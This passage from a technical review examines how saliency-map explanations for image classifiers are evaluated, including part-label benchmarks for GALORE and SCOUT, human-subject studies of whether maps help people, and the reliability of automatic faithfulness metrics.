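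$\alpha_{a,b}^k = e^{-\left(\mathrm{KL}(\phi_a^k \Vert \phi_b^k) + \mathrm{KL}(\phi_b^k \Vert \phi_a^k)\right)}$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Identical distributions have a similarity of 1. If 90% of one species have black bills and 10% yellow, and the other species has the reverse, the similarity is about 0.03. If the second species is 80% black and 20% yellow, it is about 0.92.

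They then ranked every combination of a part and two species by similarity. The most similar 20% became the correct answers for insecurities, and the remaining 80% became those for contrasts. A part just below the cut therefore counts as a difference between the species even if it is nearly as similar as one just above.

The GALORE study scored each region by its precision, the share of labelled parts inside it that are correct answers, and its recall, the share of the correct answers that it contains. Suppose the correct answers are the throat, bill and crown, where two species differ. A region containing the throat and belly has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1/3. For counterfactual explanations, the study also measured part consistency, which shows how far the regions in the two photographs cover the same parts. It is the number of parts in both regions divided by the number in either.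 If one region covers the throat and bill and the other covers the throat and wing, the part consistency is 1/3.

The second collection, ADE20K, has more than 1,000 types of scene and outlines of 150 kinds of object. The objects serve as parts, and their only attribute is how often they appear in a type of scene. An object counts towards an insecurity if it is common in both scenes, as windows are in bedrooms and living rooms. It must appear in over 30% of the pictures of each scene, and the average of the two frequencies must put the combination in the top 1%. For a contrast, the object must appear in some pictures of one scene and in none of the other. The score is the intersection over union (IoU) of the region and the objects' outlines.

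The rule for contrasts is fragile because ADE20K has only about 16 examples of each scene. An object that appears in 10% of living rooms has roughly a 19% chance of being absent from 16 pictures, and it would then count as evidence against "living room". An object found in nearly every bedroom and only one living room doesn't count at all, although it is a good clue.

### Simulated beginners and experts

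The difficulty of a "why not" question depends on the alternative. Wang and Vasconcelos assumed that beginners ask about random species and experts about similar ones, so they simulated a beginner by choosing the alternative at random and an expert by using the prediction of AlexNet, an older and weaker classifier.

They compared SCOUT with the search method from *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*. That method takes the activation grids of two photographs, tries replacing each cell of the first with each cell of the second, and keeps the swap that most raises the probability of the other class. These are the results on CUB200, with regions the size of a single grid cell:

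| Network and simulated user | Precision, search | Precision, SCOUT | Part consistency, search | Part consistency, SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, beginner | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| VGG16, expert | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| ResNet-50, beginner | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| ResNet-50, expert | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

SCOUT was also faster, processing 26.5 images per second on VGG16 compared with 0.02 for the search. Part consistency was low for both methods, though SCOUT's rose to 0.5 when the regions covered 10% of the image on VGG16 or 20% on ResNet-50.

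SCOUT's precision for beginners, 0.84 and 0.81, is barely above what random pointing should give. Under the 80% split, about 80% of the parts are correct answers by definition for two random species, so pointing at a random labelled part should give a precision of about 0.80. The expert results may be better than they look, since similar species differ in fewer parts, but the comparison doesn't include a random baseline for them.

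*Deliberative Explanations* gives a random baseline for insecurities, a precision of around 20%. With VGG16, the regions the method identified reached roughly 40% to 50%. These tests used only the 100 hardest images in each collection. The 20% matches the share of all combinations that count as ambiguous, but the five most probable classes are usually similar birds, which share more parts than random birds do. A fairer baseline would judge random regions against those same classes, and it would probably be above 20%.

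Insecurities involving three classes had even higher precision than those involving two, at the same recall. Wang and Vasconcelos find this counterintuitive and suggest that combining three maps makes it less likely to miss a shared attribute. The scoring may also contribute. They measured the similarity of three species by the least similar pair, which lowers the values, but still counted the top 20% as correct. This lowers the cut-off, so parts of closely related birds may pass it more easily.

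On ADE20K, the average IoU for insecurities rose from 8.6% when the regions covered a tenth of the image to 38.3% when they covered half. These figures are hard to interpret without a baseline, since a random region covering half the image would have an IoU of about 33% with a building that also filled half of it.

### Shifted pictures and random weights

Wang and Vasconcelos ran two further checks on GALORE. In the first, they moved the test images by 1 to 10 pixels in four directions and compared the regions before and after. The average IoU was almost always above 75%. They cite Kindermans and colleagues for this check, but Kindermans and colleagues shifted the pixel values, not the picture. The result is also unsurprising for a coarse map. With VGG16 and the usual 224 by 224 pixel images, each grid cell is 16 pixels wide, so even the largest shift was smaller than a cell.

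The second check compared how well the regions from trained networks and from networks with random weights matched the labelled parts, whereas the parameter randomisation test compares the maps directly. The trained networks did better with every attribution method, and Wang and Vasconcelos concluded that GALORE had passed.

A difference in accuracy means that the maps changed, so the check rules out a method that ignores the weights entirely. But it doesn't show how much they changed, because two completely different sets of maps could have the same accuracy. It also doesn't show which factor in the product was responsible. A contrast map could lose accuracy because the confidence map became random, even if the maps for the two species never differed much. Randomising only the layer that assigns the classes would be a better check of the contrast.

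### Two studies with people

To test the insecurities, Wang and Vasconcelos showed online workers a region of a bird photograph next to example pictures of five species. The five included the pair that the algorithm had identified as ambiguous, and the workers had to choose the two species the region most likely belonged to. For comparison, Wang and Vasconcelos also used randomly cropped regions of the same size.

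| Result | Insecurities | Random crops |
|---|---|---|
| Workers agreed with one another | 59.4% | 33.7% |
| Workers agreed with the algorithm | 51.9% | 26.3% |

Random guessing would pick the right pair one time in ten, so even random crops did better than chance. One reason may be that the two species looked more alike than the other three, and *Deliberative Explanations* does not describe how those three were chosen. The gap between 51.9% and 26.3% is harder to explain this way. But a random crop can land on leaves or sky, while an insecurity usually covers part of the bird. Random crops taken only from the bird would have shown whether the algorithm had found an especially ambiguous part. *Deliberative Explanations* presents these figures as a preliminary evaluation, and the GALORE paper repeats them four years later without that label.

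The second study tested whether counterfactual explanations help people learn to tell two species apart. It adapts an experiment from *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, where 26 graduate students averaged 78.8% with counterfactual feedback, 74.3% with Grad-CAM and 71.1% with no explanation. The advantage over no explanation was significant only at the 87% confidence level, and the advantage over Grad-CAM only at 51%. Wang and Vasconcelos overstate this result when they describe counterfactual feedback as "much more effective" than simple feedback.

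Their own design is better controlled. They chose the hooded warbler and the Kentucky warbler, which vary widely within each species and can't be told apart by colour alone. The learners first saw 20 pictures and all answered "don't know" each time. They then studied 10 pairs of pictures in which everything outside the highlighted regions was dark, and classified 20 pictures without help. Their average accuracy was 95%, compared with 60% when the regions were chosen at random and 77% when the whole picture was lit.

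The comparison with whole pictures is the important one because those learners saw everything the first group saw and more. Hiding the rest of the bird apparently helped people notice the right details. But neither paper reports how many people took part, and one pair of species isn't enough to tell how often this would happen.

A larger experiment gave a less striking result. In *Making Heads or Tails*, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) tested SCOUT on 155 pairs of easily confused species with 25 online workers. They replaced the names with "class A" and "class B", since a name like "red-headed woodpecker" reveals the answer. Workers who had studied SCOUT's regions averaged 77.4%, compared with 76.7% for the search method and 80.5% for the researchers' own method, which swaps regions that show the same body part.

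SCOUT's figure fell to 62.8% on a second set of image pairs, but Vandenhende and colleagues had picked those pairs because their own method matched parts better on them, so 77.4% is the fairer estimate. They did not include whole pictures or random regions as controls, so we don't know how much of the 77.4% came from the explanations.

In *A Machine Teaching Framework for Scalable Recognition* (2021), Wang and Vasconcelos later used SCOUT's maps to train online workers to label butterflies. Workers trained with the maps had an accuracy of 84.1%, compared with 80.3% for workers trained by the same algorithm without them. The standard deviations were 18 to 20 points, and adding the maps also changed which teaching pictures the algorithm selected, so the maps alone may not account for the gain.

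### What the labels leave out

The answer key describes birds and scenes, so it is the same for any network. As in the pointing game, a faithful map therefore gets no credit for marking the background, even if the network uses the sea behind two albatrosses to tell them apart.

A reviewer raised a similar problem in the NeurIPS reviews of *Deliberative Explanations* (2019). Wang and Vasconcelos had attributed one insecurity to the black legs and the solid black, fan-shaped tail that two species of raven share. The reviewer asked how they knew that the cause was not "two pointy sticks". Even if the region is right, the labels can't show which property was the cause, because the legs are black, thin and pointed. Recolouring the legs and recomputing the two probabilities would help to separate the effect of colour from that of shape.

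Part labels still provide some evidence about the network. GALORE doesn't use them to compute its maps, so if its regions cover the parts that differ between species more often than a suitable random baseline does, the network probably responds to those differences. A control that always marks the head would make the argument stronger, since a method could do well on many pairs of birds that way.

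Wang and Vasconcelos also use GALORE to compare networks. On CUB200, ResNet-50 and VGG16 classified about equally well, but ResNet-50's regions matched the labelled parts much better. They take this to suggest that ResNet-50 uses more "human-like" deliberations. That follows only if the maps describe both networks equally faithfully, and they may not. Above the layer that GALORE explains, ResNet-50 has only pooling, one linear layer and the softmax, whereas VGG16 normally has three fully connected layers. A gradient map therefore covers less computation in ResNet-50 and may be more accurate there.

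The ranking of the networks isn't stable either. The networks did not clearly differ on ADE20K. When Vandenhende and colleagues tested SCOUT on CUB200, its regions contained a labelled body part 68.1% of the time with VGG16 and 43.0% with ResNet-50. The regions in the two photographs showed the same part 18.1% of the time with VGG16 and 4.4% with ResNet-50. By the same reasoning, VGG16 would be the more human-like network.

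The case for using part labels anyway is practical. Wang and Vasconcelos argue that studies with people are cumbersome to set up, depend on who takes part, and are rarely replicable or even comparable. The difference between 95% on one pair of birds and 77.4% on 155 pairs gives some support to this argument. Anyone with CUB200 can rerun their part-label test exactly, and they used it to compare three confidence scores, five attribution methods and three networks, which would have been very slow with human learners.

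But a test of the network can be just as easy to repeat. A counterfactual explanation implies that the network would predict class B if the marked region of the image looked like the one in the other photograph. The search method makes these swaps in the network's activations and counts how many it needs to change the prediction. On CUB200 with VGG16, Vandenhende and colleagues found an average of 5.5 swaps for the search method and 3.9 for their own. They give no count for SCOUT, and Wang and Vasconcelos do not report one for GALORE. The count isn't perfect, because swapped activations can be unlike any the network produced in training, but it needs no labelled parts and would show whether the marked regions affect the prediction between the two classes.

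## Whether explanations help people

Finding out whether GALORE's regions help people do a task better takes an experiment with people, because counting the swaps needed to change a prediction would not show this. Few researchers run such experiments. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that 128 of the 18,254 explainable AI papers in their literature search (0.7%) included a human study.

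### Help, liking and trust

An explanation is useful for a task if people do that task better with it than similar people do without it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) calls the difference in average accuracy between the two groups the behavioural value of the explanation.

The comparison group should get everything except the map, because the model's prediction can help a lot by itself. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people working alone solved 24.6% of visual puzzles. People given an AI's answers solved 53.5% to 60.5%, and it made no significant difference whether they also saw a heatmap, a written explanation or the AI's probabilities. If the heatmap group had been compared only with people working alone, the heatmap would have appeared to add about 30 percentage points.

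Many studies measure opinions instead. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), for example, had 65 graduate students rate whether a map gave enough information to understand a decision and whether it made them trust the classification. Higher trust helps only if people trust the model more when it is right than when it is wrong. In the puzzle study, people with written explanations agreed with 84.2% of the AI's correct answers but recovered from only 16.2% of its errors. People who saw the AI's probabilities agreed with fewer correct answers (75.8%) but recovered from more errors (37.5%).

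### Predicting what the network will do

One way to test understanding is to show people examples of a network's behaviour and ask them to predict its output on new images. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) reports such a study with 64 people with technical backgrounds. For each of 14 photographs, participants studied 12 similar photographs and a VGG16 network's results on them, then predicted whether the network would detect a cat or a horse in the new one. Half of the participants also saw LRP maps of the examples. The network's scores were shown to half of the people who saw maps and half of those who didn't.

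Participants with saliency maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% without them (p = 0.045). The scores made no significant difference. Both groups did badly on the network's mistakes. Across all participants, accuracy was 79.4% when the network had correctly detected the animal, 46.9% when it had raised a false alarm and 36.7% when it had missed the animal.

The paper's conclusion gives higher scores for images that the network got wrong, 49.2% and 43.8%, apparently for the group with maps. If so, and if the groups were equal in size, the group without maps scored about 45% and 30%, and nearly all the benefit came from these images. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design does not support firm conclusions about each kind of outcome separately.

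Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used the same kind of task on a larger scale. They recruited 1,150 online workers, and about 240 passed the screening in each of three scenarios. Participants saw five training images with the model's predictions, then predicted its output on seven new images without maps, and did this three times. Each person saw only one kind of map, or none. After training with $K$ images, the usefulness of a method is

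$\text{Utility-}K = \dfrac{\text{accuracy of people trained with maps}}{\text{accuracy of people trained without maps}}$

and the overall utility summarises this ratio over the three sessions. A value of 1 means that the maps didn't help. Colin and colleagues also included a control map that marked eye-catching parts of the image without using the model, in case any map at all made people pay more attention.

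| Method | Husky or wolf | Two kinds of leaf | Two kinds of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Asterisks mark significant gains over no map. In the first scenario, the model relied on backgrounds such as snow, and Grad-CAM helped people notice this. In the second, the maps pointed non-experts to features such as veins and leaf margins. The third used foxes that an ImageNet classifier often confused, and no method helped.

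Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows which regions of an image the model uses but not which features within them matter. If the highlighted regions of two kinds of fox look alike, knowing that the ears matter doesn't reveal which ear shape leads to which answer. They found that utility fell as the highlighted regions of the two classes became more similar. This fits their explanation, but much of the pattern comes from differences between only three scenarios, which also differ in the model and the images.

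### Judging whether a prediction is right

Someone using a classifier usually wants to know whether to believe it. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 lay people a photograph with a ResNet-34's predicted label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Some participants also saw a heatmap or the three most similar training images from the predicted class. One of the heatmaps came from a program that finds the main object in a picture and doesn't use the classifier. These are the average accuracies, in per cent:

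| Shown with the prediction | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbations | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Map of the main object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, people's accuracy did not differ significantly between the heatmaps, and people did better with the similar images than with Grad-CAM. On dogs, people did significantly worse with extremal perturbations or the similar images than with the confidence alone. Two thirds of the images in the pool were misclassified, half of those because Nguyen and colleagues had altered them to fool the network. Someone who rejected every label would therefore have scored about 67%, more than any group scored on dogs, so people were evidently too willing to accept the labels.

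Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) used *HIVE*, their framework for human studies, to examine people's willingness to believe a model's predictions when shown explanations. They ran 19 studies with 50 online workers each. In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. With Grad-CAM on bird photographs, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to trust predictions. But they had no group without explanations, so participants might have trusted the predictions just as much without a map.

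In the distinction task, participants saw Grad-CAM maps for four possible classes, with the names hidden, and chose the class they thought was correct. They were right for 71.2% of the birds the network had classified correctly but only 26.4% of those it had misclassified, where guessing would give 25%. The maps therefore gave practically no help when the network was wrong, which is when users most need it.

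*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a related test. The 200 participants saw heatmaps of photographs with at least two objects and weren't told which object each map was for. Plain excitation backprop would probably do badly if people had to identify the object, since its maps hardly change from one class to another.

### Choosing a model and finding its flaw

People can also use explanations to choose between models. In a study by LIME's developers, participants judged which of two text classifiers would work better on new data. The classifier with the higher test accuracy was the worse choice. Explanations appeared to help, but Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that the study had no comparison group without explanations.

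People have more trouble finding a flaw that nobody has mentioned. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained some networks to rely on a planted cue, such as a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Only some participants were told about the possible cues.

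Without explanations, people gave the flawed model a median rating of 4. With SmoothGrad, they gave it a 3, whether or not they knew about the cues, and gave the sound model a 4. The only group that clearly rejected the flawed model, with a median rating of 2, knew about the cues and used TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations works when the cue is unknown. Müller's (2024) review of 68 user studies, *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, counts the same results as a benefit of saliency maps because the maps moved people's ratings in the right direction. Both readings are fair, but a change from "probably yes" to "unsure" would not be enough for a hospital deciding whether to use the model.

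A saliency map that highlights a tag on an X-ray doesn't prove that the model uses the tag. On hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag. The similarity was 0.65 to 0.81 for a model that relied on the tag, but still 0.46 to 0.61 for a model that ignored it. The maps also failed to reveal reliance on background blur, even to someone looking for it. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for unknown cues, but a score cannot show whether a person would notice those cues.

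### Which tasks benefit

Müller's review found 47 studies that compared saliency maps with no explanation. Of these, 55.3% reported a benefit, 70.2% a null result and 29.8% a negative effect. The figures overlap because one study can report several outcomes, and they don't show how large the effects were. Only about half of all the studies reported a statistical analysis.

Whether maps help people depends more on the task than on the choice of map. The evidence that they help is most consistent for finding biases in a model. Maps did little for people classifying images themselves, including medical experts. The exception was learning to tell categories apart, the use for which Wang and Vasconcelos tested GALORE's approach. In tasks about the model, maps usually helped only when its prediction was wrong, which agrees with the estimate from Alqaraawi's figures. In tasks about the image, they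 helped only when the prediction was right.

Newer studies mostly agree with the earlier ones. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports an expert study in which participants already had explanations based on named concepts. They reached 81.7% accuracy with saliency maps and 75% without them, but the difference was not significant even on a one-tailed test (p = 0.09). A survey, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), also describes user-study results as often inconsistent. As of late 2026, saliency maps are worth trying for debugging, but there is little reason to expect that adding one to a prediction will improve a user's decision.

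### Useful maps and faithful maps

A map can help people without being faithful. When Nguyen and colleagues weighted unaltered ImageNet photographs by how often each kind occurs, people with heatmaps scored roughly 2 to 4 points higher than those who saw only the classifier's confidence. Even the map of the main object, which contains no information about the classifier, produced a gain. It may have helped by directing attention to the object or by making people more sceptical, since people who saw it rejected labels more often than other participants did. Researchers testing only Grad-CAM could easily have taken the same gain as a sign that people understood the network.

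Faithful maps can also fail to help people, as a study of BagNet shows. BagNet predicts the class whose map has the largest total, so its maps are faithful by design. Kim and colleagues asked people which of four BagNet maps belonged to the predicted class, and they only had to pick the one with the most heat. On bird images, participants succeeded 50.4% of the time when the network was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. The maps for the leading classes looked too similar, so the difference that decides a prediction can be too small to see.

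People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a map they see clearly. Alqaraawi's participants listed the features they thought the network responded to. Features that a map can highlight, such as ears or legs, made up 83.9% of those named by participants who saw maps, compared with 54.6% for participants who didn't. Participants without maps more often mentioned colour and background. If the network had missed a horse because the picture was dark, the maps could have drawn attention away from the reason.

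A study may find that a saliency map doesn't help people for at least two reasons. The map may contain nothing that people don't already know, or they may fail to use what it contains. *Explanations are a Means to an End* distinguishes these cases by estimating how well an ideal user could do with the same information. In a reanalysis of a study on judging the sentiment of text, the explanations added almost nothing to what people could work out for themselves, so better training in reading them would not have helped.

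### Automatic scores as predictors of benefit

Researchers could skip most user studies if automatic scores predicted how much a map helps people, but two studies found only weak or near-zero correlations between such scores and people's accuracy or confidence. Nguyen and colleagues compared people's accuracy on correctly classified images with three scores for the maps they had seen. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were 0.21 for the pointing game, 0.22 for IoU and 0.15 for localisation. For Grad-CAM on dogs and for extremal perturbations on both datasets, they ranged from −0.12 to 0.07. Kim and colleagues found a correlation near zero between people's confidence in a prediction and the map's scores on the pointing game, the energy-based pointing game and IoU.

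These correlations probably understate the relationship, because only about two people judged each combination of image and map in Nguyen's study. If the true rate of correct answers varied between images with a standard deviation of 15 points around 75%, a true correlation of 0.48 would appear as about 0.22 with two answers per image. But noise cannot reduce a strong correlation to zero, and most of the results were close to zero.

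Deletion scores were no better at predicting which methods help people. Colin and colleagues found a weak and possibly negative relationship between a method's deletion score and how much it helped people, and some of the least useful methods had some of the best scores. However, they compared only six methods in three scenarios, in one of which the explanations gave no benefit, and deletion is a doubtful measure of faithfulness. The result is therefore better evidence against using deletion scores to choose a map for people than against faithfulness as a goal.

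Automatic scores don't predict people's opinions of explanations well either. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found that the scores agreed only weakly with human ratings of counterfactual explanations, and that combining several scores did not reliably improve the agreement.

### Should human studies be the final test?

Developers usually justify saliency maps by what people will do with them, which is an argument for testing the maps with people. Only such studies can reveal misreading, excessive trust or a map that adds nothing to the prediction. Cost is a weaker objection than it used to seem. Colin and colleagues estimate the cost at about $50 per method and scenario, and Kim and colleagues paid $70 for a study with 50 people. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the time and expertise needed to design the task are a larger burden.

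Small samples are a more serious problem. In the distinction task with Grad-CAM on birds, individual accuracy had a standard deviation of 33 points, so the average for 50 people has a margin of error of about 9 points. Such a study could reliably separate two methods only if they differed by roughly 13 points, which is more than most of the gains reported here.

Results also depend on how researchers present the explanations. Kim and colleagues showed participants a simplified version of one method, ProtoTree, which reaches a decision in up to 10 steps, because the full version had overwhelmed people in pilot studies. Colin and colleagues object to such changes because complexity is part of what a test should measure. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) describes a survey in which the organiser redrew the maps from three methods in a uniform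 style. This makes the comparison fairer, but people then judge the redrawn maps rather than the software's actual output.

The most basic objection is that human benefit is the wrong test for some claims. The map of the main object did about as well as Grad-CAM on ImageNet, but it does not explain the classifier, and a larger study would not change that. A claim that a map shows what the network used has to be tested on the network. A developer who claims that a map helps radiologists does need a study of radiologists doing their own task, with a comparison group that sees the prediction without the map.

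## Whether the tests agree with one another

There are many tests, and they often favour different maps. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) examined the tests themselves in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, using an approach from psychology, where researchers also try to measure things they can't observe directly. A reliable test gives consistent results, and a valid one measures what it is meant to measure. Nobody can fully check validity without knowing the correct maps. Reliability is easier to check, and a test can't be valid without it.

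A good test should rank explanation methods similarly on different images and agree with other tests of the same property. It should also rank a deliberately bad explanation last.

### From one image to the next

Tomsett's group treated each image as a judge that ranks the explanation methods, and measured how far the judges agreed with Krippendorff's alpha:

$\alpha = 1 - \dfrac{D_o}{D_e}$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. Values below 0.65 usually count as unreliable.

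The study used a small network and the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. It compared gradient size, gradient times input, DeepSHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, a close relative of the z-plus rule, and added an edge detector for comparison. The main test removed up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels, most relevant first, and averaged the fall in the class score. Alpha was highest, at 0.48, when the average colour replaced the removed pixels. It was 0.37 without the edge detector, which was easy to rank, and only 0.13 when random colours replaced the pixels.

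This is less damaging than it looks for someone who wants to know which method is better on average. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability grows with the number of judges. If we treat alpha as an average correlation between rankings, which is roughly right, the average over 100 images has a reliability of

$\dfrac{100 \times 0.13}{1 + 99 \times 0.13} \approx 0.94$

The low alpha matters more to a doctor looking at one scan, because the method with the best average score may not have produced the best map for that scan.

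Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, measured alpha for tests of where the heat falls. They arranged photographs in two-by-two mosaics, two of the class being explained and two of other classes. Positive heat on the right photographs counts as a true positive ($tp$) and on the wrong ones as a false positive ($fp$). Negative heat is a true negative on the wrong photographs and a false negative ($fn$) on the right ones. From these totals they computed seven scores normally used to judge classifiers, including

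$\text{precision} = \dfrac{tp}{tp + fp}, \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \dfrac{tp}{tp + fn}$

Alpha for precision, with eight explanation methods on ResNet50, was 0.88 on mosaics of cats and sports cars, 0.71 on mosaics from all ImageNet classes, and 0.25 on mosaics of two similar breeds of mountain dog. On VGG11 the values were 0.56, 0.56 and 0.14. The low values for the dogs may not reflect a flaw in the test, since a network that can hardly tell the breeds apart is unlikely to rely much more on one pair of photographs than on the other.

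Sensitivity ranked the four methods that produce negative heat much more consistently than precision did, with an alpha of 0.98 compared with 0.24 on the mountain dogs with ResNet50. But a map that spreads positive heat evenly over the whole mosaic has a perfect sensitivity of 1, because it contains no negative heat. One of the four methods, B-cos, a type of network that supplies its own maps, produced almost no negative heat. The test may therefore have ranked the methods consistently by how rarely they give negative values, which is weak evidence that they found the right dog.

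### Eleven tests of faithfulness

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) compares many more tests. Its benchmark, LATEC, covers 17 explanation methods, 20 tests and nine datasets of photographs, medical volumes and other three-dimensional data, with three networks for each dataset. In total, it includes 7,560 combinations and 326,790 maps. Eleven of the tests are meant to measure faithfulness, six measure how stable a map is under small changes, and three measure how complex it is.

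These are some of the ranks on images for five of the faithfulness tests, where 1 is the best of the 17 methods:

| Method | Pixel flipping | Region perturbation | Deletion | Insertion | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gradients | 4 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| LRP attention | 1 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Guided backprop | 2 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 17 |
| Occlusion | 16 | 3 | 15 | 12 | 8 |
| LIME | 17 | 16 | 17 | 17 | 10 |

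Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over many baselines, and LRP attention combines a transformer's attention weights with relevance scores. Guided backprop came second on pixel flipping and last on ROAD.

Klein's group checked whether each method's ranks varied less between tests than random ranks would. This was true in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, gradient times input, Score-CAM and DeepLIFT. The tests agreed much more often on expected gradients, DeepSHAP and Kernel SHAP, though they mostly ranked Kernel SHAP poorly.

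Occlusion came third in region perturbation because both cover a whole patch of the image at a time. It came 16th in pixel flipping and 15th in deletion, which remove pixels in much finer steps. Klein and colleagues conclude that a method tends to rank higher on a test that works in the same way.

The three complexity tests agreed almost perfectly, but Klein's group don't trust them. The tests rated Grad-CAM's smooth maps as more complex than LRP's scattered ones because they score each pixel separately, regardless of whether the marked pixels are close together. Since all three share this approach, their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

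### Correlations over images and over methods

In *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, Vandersmissen and Oramas (2023) ran six tests on eight explanation methods, using ImageNet photographs with VGG16 and ResNet-50. They discussed excitation backprop but didn't test it, and LATEC doesn't include it either. The closest method in LATEC is the z-plus rule on transformers, which tied for last place on image faithfulness. That result doesn't carry over to excitation backprop, because excitation backprop requires non-negative activations.

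Vandersmissen and Oramas took each method separately and correlated its scores on different tests over the images. These are the ranges over the eight methods on ResNet-50, after reversing scores where necessary so that higher always means better:

| Pair of tests | Correlation over images |
|---|---|
| Deletion and ROAD | 0.70 to 0.93 |
| Average drop and ROAD | −0.05 to 0.41 |
| Pointing game and any other test | −0.30 to 0.09 |
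| Insertion and deletion | −0.72 to −0.64 |

They infer from the last row that insertion and deletion define a good explanation in opposite ways. The correlations don't show this, because images also differ in how confidently the network classifies them. Map A from the earlier four-region example has a deletion area of 0.2625 and an insertion area of 0.5125. If a second image had an equally good map, but the network's scores for it were a third as high throughout, its areas would be 0.0875 and 0.171, which are better on deletion and worse on insertion. Many images that differed in this way would produce a strong negative correlation even if all the maps were equally good.

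Someone choosing an explanation method needs to know whether two tests rank the methods alike, which can be quite different from whether they agree on individual images. In the average scores reported by Vandersmissen and Oramas, average drop and ROAD rank the eight methods similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.74, although the two tests hardly agreed from image to image. For ROAD and the pointing game the rank correlation is 0.38, which could easily be chance with only eight methods. Conversely, deletion and ROAD agreed closely from image to image in Vandersmissen and Oramas's study, but their rankings of methods in LATEC were negatively correlated.

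### Different questions and unstable answers

We should expect the tests to disagree sometimes. A map that highlights the water under a boat, for example, can fail the pointing game but pass a deletion test. Deletion and insertion also measure different things, as the example of the two dogs showed, so better settings wouldn't make them agree.

A test is defective if two versions of it disagree because of a detail that nobody choosing a map would care about. In the main test run by Tomsett and colleagues, gradient times input came first when removed pixels were filled with the average colour, but DeepSHAP came first when they were filled with random colours. The two versions' scores for individual images had correlations of 0.57 to 0.77, although both removed exactly the same pixels. If each fill-in defines its own question, as one could argue in the spirit of Sarpong and Commey, researchers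 should explain why readers would want the answer to the question they chose.

The two causes can also occur together. When Tomsett's group removed the least relevant pixels first, which should keep the score high if the map is good, the ranking reversed. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and gradient times input did worst.

Part of the reason is that, in maps with negative values, "least relevant" means the strongest evidence against the class. The network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so removing opposing evidence could hardly raise the score. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was 80% or less, the methods with negative values did better than random removal. The rest seems to come from the fill-in, because maps that resemble edge detection give low values to plain areas, and painting a plain area in the average colour removes little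 information.

### Bad explanations that score well

A test that ranks an edge detector near the top has failed to detect a bad explanation. Domeniconi's group ran the same kind of check with Fake-CAM and other fake explanations. Fresz and colleagues concede that a map with a single highlighted pixel could get perfect scores on their tests.

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a general procedure called MetaQuantus. It disturbs either the image or the network's weights, then recomputes the maps and their test scores. If the disturbance is too slight to change the prediction, the scores and the ranking of the methods should stay the same. If it is strong enough to change the prediction, the explanation should get a worse score. MetaQuantus combines the results into a number from 0 to 1. On ImageNet, the ten tests examined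 scored between 0.48 and 0.70. Faithfulness correlation, which compares the heat on groups of pixels with the effect of removing them, scored lowest, while pixel flipping and the parameter randomisation test scored highest.

In the ImageNet experiment, which compared three explanation methods, only about a third of the methods kept their rank under faithfulness correlation after a slight disturbance to the images (34%) or the weights (33%). Shuffling three methods at random also leaves a third of them in place on average, so the test's rankings were no more stable than chance. Under pixel flipping, about 71% of the methods kept their rank.

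The pointing game, by contrast, gave stable rankings, but strong noise in the image lowered its score in only 19.6% of cases, and strong noise in the weights in only 2.6%. Hedström and colleagues suggest that even a poor map can easily hit a large object. MetaQuantus also counts ties as failures, which lowers the pointing game's results because a test that records only hits and misses produces many ties. The share of heat on the object, which uses the same annotations but can take any value, fell in 57% of cases with image noise and 36% with weight noise.

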